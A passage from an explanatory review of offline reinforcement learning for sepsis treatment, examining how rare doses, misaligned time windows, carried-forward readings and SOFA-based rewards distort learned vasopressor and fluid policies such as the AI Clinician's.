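| States where it includes a vasopressor | 87 | 1 |

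These states account for 26.2% of all transitions in the training data. The way Ji and colleagues chose the states partly explains the low counts, but not the vasopressor recommendations. In 49 of the 100 states, the policy recommended a vasopressor dose from the upper half of the non-zero range.

Ji and colleagues say only that the high doses "may be linked to small sample sizes". The dose grid makes the link more plausible. Of its 25 combinations, 20 include a vasopressor and 10 include one of the two highest levels. Random choices from the grid would therefore give about 80 vasopressor recommendations in 100 states, 40 of them at high doses, which is not far from the 87 and 49 observed. The comparison is rough, because the filter had already removed most combinations. Still, where doctors hardly ever give vasopressors, most of the rare options include one, so a policy that favours rare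 doses that had good outcomes by chance will appear to favour vasopressors.

This casts some doubt on the AI Clinician's best-known recommendation, to use more vasopressor and less fluid. Using more vasopressor isn't wrong in itself. *Smart Imitator*, a method that learns from doctors' imperfect decisions, also produced policies that use more of it than the doctors did, and its developers cite clinical trials in support. But the case for more vasopressor has to rest on those trials, because counts of six are too small to support it.

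In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues said that the AI Clinician chooses only among decisions that doctors made relatively often. They reported that doctors chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states, nearly a third, where doctors chose it 5% of the time or less. The 6 uses in 632 come from the replication, whose clusters may not match the original ones, but they show that the published method can recommend actions doctors rarely took.

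### Leaving intensive care on vasopressors

Ji and colleagues also used the transition table to simulate the heart-surgery patient's course under the policy. In most of the five simulations, she was still on vasopressors when she left intensive care, and in two she left within four hours of receiving them. Doctors would normally wean a patient off vasopressors and then monitor the patient for a while before discharge.

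They found something similar in a man who had collapsed and turned out to have pneumonia and stage IIIA lung cancer. He died after he, his family and his doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment. In all five simulated courses he was alive at 90 days, and in two of them he left after the first four hours. The policy recommended only restrained use of fluids and vasopressors, which would not have treated the tumour.

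Across the test patients, 52.8% of simulated discharges that led to survival happened on a non-zero vasopressor dose, compared with 4.9% of such discharges in the training data. For large doses, the figures were 31.2% and 2.6%. The policy gives vasopressors more often than doctors do, so some increase would be expected, but patients who are about to be discharged should need the drugs less than other patients.

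Part of the explanation is that the code cuts off the data after 20 windows, or 80 hours, and sends patients who are still in intensive care straight to their 90-day outcome. The transition table doesn't track time, so it spreads these exits over every visit to the same state, even though they happen only after window 20.

Suppose, in an invented example, that patients visit some state 100 times. Ninety of the visits are in the middle of a stay, and 2 of those end with the patient really leaving. The other 10 are in window 20, where the code sends every patient to a final outcome. The table then gives a 12% chance of leaving from this state in any window, when the true chance is about 2%. Over five windows in the state, the chance of leaving becomes 47% instead of 11%. Patients who are still in intensive care after 80 hours may well be critically ill and on several drugs, so a patient in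 the same condition on the first day also gets the same 12% chance of immediate discharge. If most of the 10 were alive at 90 days, most of those false exits also earn the full +100.

Ji and colleagues confirmed that the table overestimates the chance of leaving at the steps before the cut-off. An earlier check by Komorowski and colleagues had missed this. In response to Jeter and colleagues' complaint that nobody had shown how well the table fitted the data, they simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. The simulated stays averaged 14.51 windows and the real ones 14.42, but Ji and colleagues point out that averages can agree while the distributions differ. The lengths of real stays followed a bell-shaped distribution, whereas simulated stays were most often short, and longer ones were steadily rarer.

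The figures in the reply are consistent with this. Real stays had a standard deviation of 3.75 windows. The reply gives 0.23 for simulated stays, but this appears to be the standard deviation of averages over batches of 2,500. If so, the standard deviation for individual simulated stays would be about $0.23\times\sqrt{2500}\approx 11.5$ windows, roughly three times the real figure.

The cut-off can explain only part of the 52.8%. Among patients who were still in intensive care at window 20 and went on to survive, 10.3% were on vasopressors in that window, and they make up at most about 6% of all survivors. The four-hour windows also contribute, because the code records the highest vasopressor dose in each one. A patient who came off the drug in the first half hour of their last window and was stable for the rest of it still counts as leaving on the drug.

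Small patient counts probably explain the rest. If one of six patients who received some dose happened to be discharged in that window, the table gives the dose a one-in-six chance of immediate discharge. The policy can then recommend that dose to every patient in the state for as long as they stay there.

### Keeping a policy close to what doctors do

The simplest remedy is a higher minimum count. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built their benchmark table by nearly the same method as the AI Clinician, but kept only dose combinations that doctors had used more than 20 times in a state. They also built a looser version that required more than 5 uses. The best possible policy had a survival rate of 96% in the looser version and 88% in the stricter one, compared with 77% in the data. They suspect the 96% came from rare doses that had turned out well by chance. When they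 deleted permitted doses at random, the best policy's results varied more in the looser version, as expected if they depended on a few lucky entries.

Under the looser version's best policy, patients also stayed in intensive care for 24.8 windows on average, nearly twice as long as in the data. A likely reason is that a dose used six times with no immediate deaths has a death risk of exactly zero in the table. This benchmark has no discounting, so a policy loses nothing by keeping a patient on such doses until a discharge occurs.

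A higher minimum count leaves fewer options and removes some ordinary practice. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, found that only 2,238 of the benchmark's 17,825 pairings of a state with a dose combination pass the 20-use filter, about three per state. Although each filtered-out combination is rare in its state, the chance that doctors give at least one during a stay is 47.6%.

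Nobody knows how those choices affect patients, so the benchmark's results depend on an assumption. By default, it treats a filtered-out dose as an average of the permitted ones, which gives the doctors a survival rate of 78%. That rate would be 42% if every such dose were fatal and 89% if every one led to survival. The higher figure is slightly above the 87.5% that Alif and colleagues calculate for the best policy using only permitted doses. The benchmark can therefore show that a policy beats the doctors only if we assume that rarely used doses have no hidden benefit.

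Obeying a low minimum count also doesn't make a policy's score trustworthy. Alif and colleagues tested this on a sepsis simulator whose behaviour they knew. They built a table from 2,000 simulated stays, permitted only doses used at least 5 times, and compared several learning methods restricted to those doses. Five methods beat a sixth on that table in 89 comparisons that had passed a check for the effect of missing data, but the sixth did better in all 89 when the methods were compared in the simulator itself.

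#### Constrained learning

Other methods build the restriction into the learning itself. Batch-constrained Q-learning first estimates how likely doctors are to give each dose to a particular patient. It discards doses below a chosen probability and picks the most valuable of those that remain. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, applied it to 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III, with time windows from one to eight hours. They scored the policies by weighted importance sampling and also reported the effective sample size,

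$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. If 100 patients have equal weights the result is 100, and if one patient outweighs all the others it is close to 1.

Their scale runs from 0 to 100 and can be read as a survival percentage. The doctors scored 94.09. Policies scored close to 100 when the effective sample size was small, and lower as it grew. One policy had a test score of 96.88 with an effective sample size of 2.19. The six-patient problem therefore also affects the evaluation. When 94% of patients survive, both patients in a sample of two will usually survive whatever the policy recommends.

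Sun and Tang therefore required a minimum effective sample size when choosing policies. With four-hour windows, their main version scored 94.92 (95% interval 92.53 to 96.73), with an effective sample size of 162. That score is less than one point above the doctors' and well within the margin of error. The selected policies still distributed their doses very differently from doctors. The constraint limits which doses a policy may choose but not how often it chooses them, so a dose that doctors give to one patient in ten can become the recommendation for all ten.

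Conservative Q-learning doesn't forbid any dose. It adds a penalty during training:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sum_{\tilde a}\exp Q(s,\tilde a)-Q(s,a)\Bigr]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of the dose $a$ that the doctor gave in state $s$, $\tilde a$ ranges over the alternatives, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest value among the alternatives, so the penalty grows when another dose has a much higher estimated value than the one the patient received. A rare dose then needs more than a few good outcomes to have the highest estimated value.

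Conservative Q-learning and batch-constrained learning do not fully prevent policies from choosing rarely used doses. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that conservative Q-learning may still assign high values to doses with weak support in the data. When Alif and colleagues tested both methods on ICU-Sepsis, a simple version of conservative Q-learning had a 3.6% chance per stay of choosing a dose with fewer than 20 recorded uses, and batch-constrained learning had a 13.3% chance.

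Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, raise another problem. A series of individually ordinary doses can bring a patient into a condition unlike any in the records, where the estimates are unreliable. They added a "guardian", a classifier that flags unfamiliar combinations of condition and dose, and tested it on 18,923 stays from MIMIC-III. They combined it with conservative learning and with two methods that plan treatment using a fitted model of how patients respond:

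| Method | Concordance with doctors | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative learning with guardian | 91% | 5.5% |
| Conservative learning alone | 79% | 4.9% |
| Model-based planning with guardian | 57% | 2.3% |
| Model-based planning with guardian and limits on oxygen and urine output | 55% | 1.4% |
| Doctors | – | 6.3% |

Without the guardian, both model-based methods had almost no concordance with doctors. With it, the better one had an estimated mortality 78% below the doctors'. Across the table, estimated mortality falls steadily as concordance falls, and the estimates also become less reliable. Yan and colleagues present the lower mortality as the benefit of being free to improve on doctors, but the same numbers would appear if departing from practice merely left more room for error. Only a trial could show which explanation is right.

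Staying close to the records also risks copying what doctors do for reasons the records don't show, as the model that cut treatment when lactate rose may have done. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao counter this by weighting each recorded dose by the inverse of how likely doctors were to give it, with weights kept between 0.1 and 10. A rare dose can then count up to a hundred times as much as a common one when the model estimates values. This has the opposite effect to a minimum count, because it gives a few lucky patients more influence. Their model also uses the conservative penalty, which works to reduce that influence.

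#### Showing the uncertainty

Another approach is to give the doctor a range of doses instead of a single one. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the value of every dose on many random resamples of the patients. The system rejects doses that are clearly worse than the best one, accepts the rest and marks those that never occur in the data. This would help with many close calls, but resampling can't reveal the risk of death from a dose if all six patients who received it survived, because no resample of those patients contains a death.

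Liu and colleagues' policy also erred in the opposite direction from the one that Ji and colleagues examined, recommending the highest vasopressor doses less often than doctors gave them. Liu and colleagues attribute this bias against aggressive treatment to confounding. They grouped patients into 200 states, while the AI Clinician used 750, which may be part of the reason. Using fewer states puts more patients behind each dose, so chance matters less, but it also mixes patients of different severity, which makes the drugs look harmful. Using more states reduces the mixing but leaves more doses with only a few patients.

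All these remedies assume that the doses doctors commonly give differ enough in their effects for an algorithm to find the better ones. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) tested this with records of 33,779 patients. Models were trained to predict how a patient's severity scores would change over the next 6 to 18 hours, some with the treatments as input and some without. The predictions were about equally accurate either way, and shuffling the doses between patients made little difference. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might detect an effect. If there is none to detect, choosing between common doses would bring little benefit, and any larger benefit would have to come from doses that too few patients have received to judge their effects.

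## Treatments paired with measurements taken after them

A drug can also appear useless, or suited to the wrong patients, because of how researchers divide up time. Vasopressors raise blood pressure within minutes, but most sepsis studies summarise each patient in 4-hour windows, so a window's summary can include readings taken after the drug has worked. If the algorithm is trained as if the dose were based on that summary, it learns from information the doctor didn't have when choosing the dose.

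### One patient in four windows

Take an invented patient whose pressure is normal for the first few hours and then collapses. The half-hourly MAP readings between hours 4 and 8 are 76, 74, 52, 54, 70, 76, 78 and 80 mm Hg. A doctor starts a vasopressor just after the fourth reading, and the pressure recovers. In 4-hour windows, the stay looks like this:

| Window | Hours | Average MAP, mm Hg | Highest vasopressor dose, µg/kg/min |
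|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–4 | 76 | 0 |
| 2 | 4–8 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 8–12 | 76 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 12–16 | 78 | 0 |

An average of 70 is above the usual minimum of 65, so the low pressure no longer appears in the data. Because the usual method takes the state and the dose from the same row, window 2 becomes an example of a patient with normal pressure who received a medium dose of vasopressor.

Jeter and colleagues raised this case in their critique of the AI Clinician. They accepted 4-hour windows for measurements that change slowly, such as the white-cell count. But heart rate, blood pressure and urine output can change a lot in four hours, and the patients deteriorating fastest need treatment most. They warned that the AI Clinician could learn from such windows that it is optimal to give vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure.

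An algorithm that imitates doctors would copy this pattern directly, while one that maximises survival would adopt it only if patients with normal pressure did better with a vasopressor than without. That is unlikely in a large sample, because many patients on the drug have just been in shock, but it can easily happen by chance when only six patients in a state received the dose. Not every such row is a mistake. In window 3, the patient's pressure is normal because the drug is still running, and stopping it abruptly could lower the pressure again.

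The same error could do more damage among patients whose pressure stays low. Suppose 200 patients have a sudden fall in pressure, and doctors immediately give half of them a vasopressor:

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window average normal | 70 | 14 (20%) | 0 | – |
| Window average low | 30 | 18 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 32 (32%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

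In this example the drug cuts mortality from 50% to 32%. But the algorithm groups patients by their average pressure over the window, so the 70 treated patients whose pressure recovered join the patients with normal pressure. The only treated patients left in the low-pressure state are the 30 for whom the drug failed. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, treating low pressure has a value of −20 and withholding treatment has a value of 0, so the policy withholds it. If the state used the pressure when the decision was made, treatment would have a value of 36. A policy could therefore undertreat patients in shock even if doctors had assigned treatment at random, without any confounding.

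Using the policy creates a further mismatch. At hour 8, a doctor can enter only readings taken before hour 8. The policy returns the dose paired with similar readings in the data, which was a dose for hours 4 to 8, but the doctor gives it from hour 8 to hour 12. Testing on new patients won't expose the problem if the same code prepares their records, because the test data will also pair doses with readings taken after them.

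### Pairing each state with the next dose

The usual correction is to shift the doses by one window. If window $k$ runs from $t_k$ to $t_{k+1}$, its summary is complete only at $t_{k+1}$, so the earliest dose it can inform is the one for the window from $t_{k+1}$ to $t_{k+2}$. Sun and Tang define their data this way. For the invented patient, the shift changes every pair:

| State | Dose from the same window | Dose from the next window |
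|---|---|---|
| Window 1: MAP 76 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Window 2: MAP 70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Window 3: MAP 76 | 0.10 | 0 |

Lee, Tang and colleagues used next-window pairing in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025), a study of drugs that make the kidneys shed excess fluid. All but the first two windows lasted 24 hours and began at 6 a.m., because most ward rounds take place soon afterwards. They assumed that doctors based every decision in a window on the patient's state in the previous one. This assumption is reasonable for a treatment that doctors review each morning, but weaker for a vasopressor, which staff may adjust several times an hour.

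In a May 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo examined how common the uncorrected pairing is. According to the press release from Emory University, where Tang works, about 80% of the papers they reviewed had the error, including some of their own. Policies learned from the misaligned data gave wrong recommendations in nearly half of patient states. In simulation, the misaligned policy left mortality unchanged, while the corrected policy cut it by 8 to 10%.

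At least one news article has the mortality result backwards. Developments Today's *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research* reports that the corrected method "neither decreased nor increased patient mortality", whereas in Emory's account, fixing the error produces the mortality benefit.

The simulation is good evidence that a one-window shift can change a policy's results, but much weaker evidence that a corrected policy would save lives in a hospital, since simulated patients respond only in the ways their designers built in. The error may also matter much more in some of the papers counted in the 80% figure than in others. A drug that takes a day to act has hardly changed the readings by the end of a 4-hour window, whereas a vasopressor has usually had most of its effect by then.

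### When the correction reverses cause and effect

In the corrected data for the invented patient, the pressure is 76, the patient receives a vasopressor, and the pressure in the next state is 70. The drug now appears to come before, and even to cause, the fall in pressure that prompted it.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this happens with insulin. In the MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin infusions, they found 39,342 cases in which staff increased the insulin in response to a high glucose reading, and 2,049 in which staff reduced or stopped it in response to a low one. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one.

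Frost and colleagues then divided the records into windows of one to four hours. Whenever a reading and the response to it fall in the same window, next-window pairing moves the reading to after the response. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs, and the share rose with the length of the window. The short delays explain why. If the window boundaries fall at random, two events 14 minutes apart share a 1-hour window with probability

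$$1-\frac{14}{60}\approx 77\%$$

and a 4-hour window with probability $1-14/240\approx 94\%$.

Not every reversed pair counted in this figure would mislead an algorithm. If a patient's glucose has been high for six hours, the average for the previous window is also high, so the increase in insulin still makes sense. The harmful cases are sudden changes, where the previous window shows no sign of the problem. Frost and colleagues also found that averaging hid many episodes of high or low glucose inside normal averages and merged separate dose changes into one.

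Reversal creates a new form of confounding. After the shift, the state no longer includes the fall in pressure that led to treatment, so two patients with the same normal pressure look interchangeable even though one is about to go into shock. Doctors give the vasopressor to that patient, who is also more likely to die. In the training data, the drug therefore appears to have been given to a stable patient who then deteriorated.

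Neither pairing therefore suits a treatment given within minutes of its cause. Pairing within a window gives the policy readings taken after the treatment, while pairing across windows removes the readings that prompted it. A doctor could at least follow a policy trained on the corrected, across-window pairing, because it relies only on readings already taken, but the policy would be slow to respond. The invented patient looks well at hour 4, so the policy might recommend no drug until hour 8, after the pressure had been low for three hours.

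### Shorter windows

Shortening the windows reduces both problems, because a cause and its response are less likely to fall in the same window, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible policy. Jeter and colleagues used 1-hour windows, and their policy still left a patient's low blood pressure untreated for much of a 15-hour period.

Sun and Tang tested the effect of window length, keeping everything else as constant as possible. They note that Schulam and Saria showed in theory in 2018 that cutting time into steps can bias what an algorithm learns, and that Lu and colleagues later obtained a substantially different sepsis policy from 1-hour windows, but they knew of no controlled comparison. They prepared the same patients' records with windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, shifted the doses by one window in each version and learned a separate policy from each.

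Scores from 1-hour data and 8-hour data are hard to compare because they come from different tests, so Sun and Tang tested every policy on every version of the data. When they tested a 4-hour policy on 1-hour data, they applied its chosen dose level to all four steps. When they tested a 1-hour policy on 4-hour data, it could choose only at the start of each window, and they assumed that it repeated its choice for the remaining three hours.

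The table gives the estimated scores for their main version, which can be read as survival percentages, with effective sample sizes in brackets.

| Policy learned from | Tested on 1 h data | Tested on 2 h data | Tested on 4 h data | Tested on 8 h data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h windows | 95.8 (48) | 93.5 (74) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (341) |
| 2 h windows | 96.3 (47) | 95.2 (81) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (327) |
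| 4 h windows | 97.6 (26) | 91.4 (45) | 94.9 (162) | 92.7 (311) |
| 8 h windows | 93.3 (50) | 91.8 (81) | 94.4 (144) | 94.1 (306) |

Sun and Tang conclude that policies learned from 1-hour and 2-hour windows performed best and most stably overall. The table favours those policies only slightly. The doctors' score of 94.09 lies inside the 95% interval in 15 of the 16 comparisons. On 2-hour data, the intervals for the 2-hour policy (92.6 to 97.1) and the 8-hour policy (88.7 to 95.4) overlap.

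The ranking of the policies also changed when a neural network, rather than a comparison with similar patients, estimated the doctors' choices during learning. The 8-hour policy then had the highest score on 1-hour data, 96.4, but with an effective sample size of only 16.

The scores are least informative on the data with the most accurate timing. An 80-hour record contains 20 four-hour windows but 80 one-hour windows, and each extra step gives the policy another chance to differ from the doctor. Among the candidate policies that Sun and Tang considered, the effective sample size reached more than 350 on 8-hour data but only about 80 on 1-hour data. Testing a 1-hour policy on coarser data gives a steadier estimate, but it leaves out the policy's main expected advantage, the ability to react within the longer window.

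### Insulin policies in a simulator

A simulator avoids this trade-off because researchers can let a policy treat virtual patients and observe what happens. Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for some insulin systems. They modified the simulator so that decisions came at random intervals, from 10 minutes to two hours apart.

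They first trained a reinforcement-learning program in the simulator until it was competent but imperfect, then used it in place of a clinician. The offline methods learned from records of its treatment decisions. The team prepared versions of these records with the original timing, with a separate decision every 10 minutes, and with averages over two or four hours. For the averaged versions, they took the readings from the window before the dose, so these data are already corrected for misalignment.

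Q-learning policies learned from the original timing did better than the stand-in clinician. With 4-hour windows, every method did worse than the stand-in, and some policies scored up to 60% lower than those learned from the original timing. Behavioural cloning only tries to copy the recorded decisions, but when it learned from averaged data, nearly every simulated stay ended early because the patient's glucose had become dangerously high or low. Since behavioural cloning doesn't search for the highest value, it failed because the copied decisions were poor, not because of a few lucky outcomes.

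Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal the problem, because on the averaged data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved in the simulator. Its predictions for the Q-learning policies were fairly accurate on the original timing and on the 10-minute version. This matters because 45 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had tested their policies only on past records, and 43 had divided those records into regular time steps.

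In an earlier version of the study, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost and colleagues proposed three mechanisms for the losses. One is that averaging creates sequences of events that never happened. For example, a brief, large increase in insulin becomes a long, gentle one, and the algorithm attributes the change in glucose to a dose that nobody gave. The reversed pairs, in which a treatment is matched with a measurement taken after it, are also sequences that never happened.

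Another mechanism is a mismatch between the time between decisions in training and in use. A policy trained on decisions every 10 minutes may choose a high infusion rate because, in training, it could lower the rate 10 minutes later. If the next decision comes two hours later, the patient receives the high rate for the whole two hours.

The remaining mechanism is the build-up of small errors. Someone who sets an infusion and leaves it for two hours makes one decision, but the 10-minute data record it as twelve. If each decision had a 2% chance of taking the patient into a condition that the records don't cover, the chance of this happening at least once in twelve decisions would be about 22%. Frost and colleagues suspect this is why policies learned from the 10-minute data did worse than expected even when they could act every 10 minutes.

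These explanations fit the results, but the experiment doesn't measure how much each contributes. It also combines the effects of distorted data with those of a different decision interval. Policies trained on 4-hour averages had to act every 10 minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, never every four hours as in training. Testing at shorter intervals is reasonable because no ward runs on a 4-hour timetable, but a hospital could in principle ask for a recommendation only every four hours.

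Two other features of the study limit how far its results apply to sepsis. The simulated decisions came at random times, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient is getting worse, and this difference could make the losses larger or smaller. The study also tested only methods that learn doses or their values directly from the data. The AI Clinician first builds a transition table and then solves it, so the 60% figure can't be applied to it.

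#### Keeping the real intervals

Frost and colleagues recommend leaving the original intervals in place. The method they used, a semi-Markov decision process, records how long each decision lasted, $\Delta t$, along with the state, the dose and the reward. The estimated value of a dose then moves towards

$$r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward collected during the interval and $s'$ is the state at the next decision. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the algorithm multiplies the value of the next state by 0.995 after half an hour and by 0.923 after eight hours. In ordinary windowed data, every step has the same length and the same discount.

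*Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) gives a general way to adapt value-based methods to irregular intervals. Its adapted version of batch-constrained learning was more robust to scarce or noisy data than two simpler methods. The paper also applies the approach to warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust at varying intervals. Few studies have adopted the approach, and only one of the 50 that Frost and colleagues reviewed explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

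Keeping the intervals also leaves a practical problem for sepsis, because intensive-care records show when a doctor changed a dose but not when a doctor assessed the patient and decided to leave the dose unchanged. If the data include only the changes, the algorithm has no examples of a decision to wait. Researchers could add such decisions at regular intervals, but they would then partly be using windows again.

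### Old readings, extra readings and readings set by staff

Even with perfect alignment, the numbers in a window may not describe the patient at that time, because researchers often have no new measurement for the window and have to fill the gap. *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) uses the same procedure as the AI Clinician on 278,598 windows of sepsis data. It carries old values forward, up to a time limit that depends on the type of measurement, and then borrows values from similar patients.

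Carrying a value forward is harmless for some data. An infusion pump runs at the same rate until somebody changes it, so the last recorded rate is the current one, and Frost and colleagues filled in insulin rates this way. Lactate, however, changes between tests. Suppose a patient has a lactate of 5 mmol/L at hour 3, receives a large volume of fluid between hours 4 and 8 and improves, but is not tested again until hour 13, when the level is 2. If the time limit allows, the windows for hours 4 to 8 and 8 to 12 both show a lactate of 5, so the fluid appears to have had no effect. The improvement appears only in the window from hour 12, after the doctors have stopped giving fluid, so the algorithm may attribute it to giving no fluid.

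An old lactate value can appear in the same state as a blood pressure measured minutes ago. A table of states doesn't show how old each value is unless the researchers add its age as a separate variable. Filling gaps from similar patients, by contrast, tends to make an unusual patient look more typical.

How often staff take a reading can distort the state as well. Return to the invented patient, and simplify the second window to one hour at a MAP of 53 and three hours at 76. With one reading an hour, the average is 70. If a nurse takes twelve readings during the hour of low pressure and one in each of the others, a plain average of the fifteen readings is

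$$\frac{12\times 53+3\times 76}{15}\approx 58$$

The pressure followed the same course in both cases, but the patient looks stable in one record and in shock in the other. Weighting each reading by the time it covers would remove this difference.

How often doctors order tests also depends on what they suspect. The clearest figures on this come from a warning system rather than a treatment policy. Becker's Hospital Review reported on a study of a model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only predictions from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote both this study and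 the 2026 misalignment study, suspected that some of the model's data reflect doctors' suspicion of sepsis.

A treatment policy could pick up the same signal. If doctors order a certain test when they are about to start a vasopressor, the presence of a result helps predict the dose. A policy that relies on the result's presence would partly be following the doctor's judgement, and could give poor advice in a hospital where staff order the test routinely.

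Some variables in the state record treatment. Sun and Tang's include whether the patient is on a ventilator and the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, which staff set. Sun and Tang pair each state with the next dose, so these settings are already known when the policy chooses and don't leak future information. If each state were paired with the dose from the same time window, the settings could include a doctor's response to the same deterioration that led to the vasopressor. With either pairing, a high oxygen setting may reflect failing lungs or a cautious doctor.

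Removing everything that depends on treatment is a poor solution, because a normal blood pressure means something different in a patient on a strong vasopressor. Sun and Tang give the network that summarises each patient's history both the readings and the earlier doses, so it can distinguish a normal pressure on the drug from a normal pressure without it. Ren and Liao's model doesn't receive the earlier doses, so it can't distinguish these cases as easily. The SOFA score makes them harder to distinguish in another way, because its circulation points depend partly on the vasopressor dose.

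## Abrupt dose changes and rewards built from severity scores

Some researchers also build the reward from the SOFA score, because survival alone is such a weak signal. Riachi and colleagues note that relying on it makes learning less efficient and estimates of a policy's value noisier. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, therefore added a smaller reward after every 4-hour window, based on changes in SOFA and lactate:

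$$r_t=-0.025\,\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA}_{t+1}=\text{SOFA}_t>0]-0.125\,(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}-\text{SOFA}_t)-2\tanh(\text{lactate}_{t+1}-\text{lactate}_t)$$

The first term subtracts 0.025 if the score is above zero and hasn't changed. The second subtracts 0.125 for each point the score rises and adds the same for each point it falls. The third subtracts when lactate rises and adds when it falls, but never by more than 2, because the tanh function levels off at 1. At the end of the stay, the algorithm receives +15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of constants and kept the intermediate rewards small so that they would not outweigh survival.

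With these constants, lactate affects the reward far more than SOFA does. A fall in lactate from 4 to 3 mmol/L earns 1.52, about as much as a fall of 12 SOFA points. The penalty for an unchanged SOFA score is the same at 2 points as at 20 and adds up to less than 0.5 in reward over a 72-hour record, so it can explain little of the undertreatment of very ill patients that Riachi and colleagues linked to this reward.

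### From no drug to the highest dose in one step

The reward does not account for how fast a dose changes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this mattered. Their work was part of a safety programme linked to later hazard analysis of the AI Clinician. They trained a neural network on MIMIC-III using a close adaptation of Raghu's method, including the SOFA and lactate reward. The network's five vasopressor levels had median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 µg/kg/min, so the largest possible change in one step was from 0 to 0.786 or back.

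An abrupt change in noradrenaline dose is dangerous because the body clears the drug within minutes. A sudden stop can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden large increase can cause very high pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. Doctors therefore raise and lower the dose gradually. Jia and colleagues count anything above 0.5 µg/kg/min as a high dose. Fluids are less of a concern because their effects change over hours.

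They looked for the largest change in each of 2,160 test patients' stays, first under the doctors and the learned policy, then under a modified policy designed to avoid such jumps:

| | Doctors | Learned policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a change of 0.786 in one step | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.87%) |
| Share of time with a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

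The policies' figures count abrupt dose changes recommended for stays that doctors had managed. No patient received those changes, so the figures measure how erratic the recommendations were, but not how much harm they would have done.

#### Why nothing leads to tapering

A policy that does not use the previous dose recommends the same dose for every patient with the same current readings. Suppose two patients have identical readings, but one is on no vasopressor and the other is on 0.786 µg/kg/min. Any of the policy's five dose levels would change the dose by more than 0.5 µg/kg/min for at least one of them. Raghu's list of 48 readings does not include the current vasopressor dose. The SOFA score partly reflects it, but only as part of a total for six organs.

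The policy also picks the dose with the highest estimated value, however narrow the margin. If giving no drug has a value of 8.0 and the top dose has a value of 7.9, the policy recommends no drug. If a slight change in the patient's condition reverses those values, the recommendation jumps to the top dose, 0.786, because nothing requires the policy to move through the doses in between.

Adding the previous dose to the state makes tapering possible, but the policy will taper only if abrupt dose changes have lower estimated values than gradual ones. The records contain few examples to learn this from because doctors rarely change doses abruptly, and 4-hour averages can hide the harm when they do.

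#### What the repair changed

Jia and colleagues made two changes. They added the change in vasopressor dose since the previous step to the state, and they added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$\lambda_2\max(|V_{\text{change}}|-0.75,\;0)$$

Here $V_{\text{change}}$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty. Full jumps became 77.5% less common, but they still affected three times as many patients as they did when doctors chose the doses.

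The threshold of 0.75 catches only a very narrow range of changes. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it is neither penalised nor counted as a full jump. A policy could therefore improve on this measure by giving a trace of the drug before the highest dose. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Jia and colleagues also plotted every patient's largest change and found the modified policy much smoother overall.

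It is less clear that the penalty caused the improvement. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss. A step usually leaves the recommended dose unchanged, because the recommendation changes only when another dose has a higher estimated value. The penalty then doesn't change either, so as written it provides no gradient to guide training. Unless the code handles this differently, the new state feature may account for most of the improvement. Jia and colleagues made both changes at once, so their results can't separate the two effects.

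The feature is described as the change between the current and previous doses. If "current" means the dose given in the same window, the state already contains part of the decision the policy is supposed to make.

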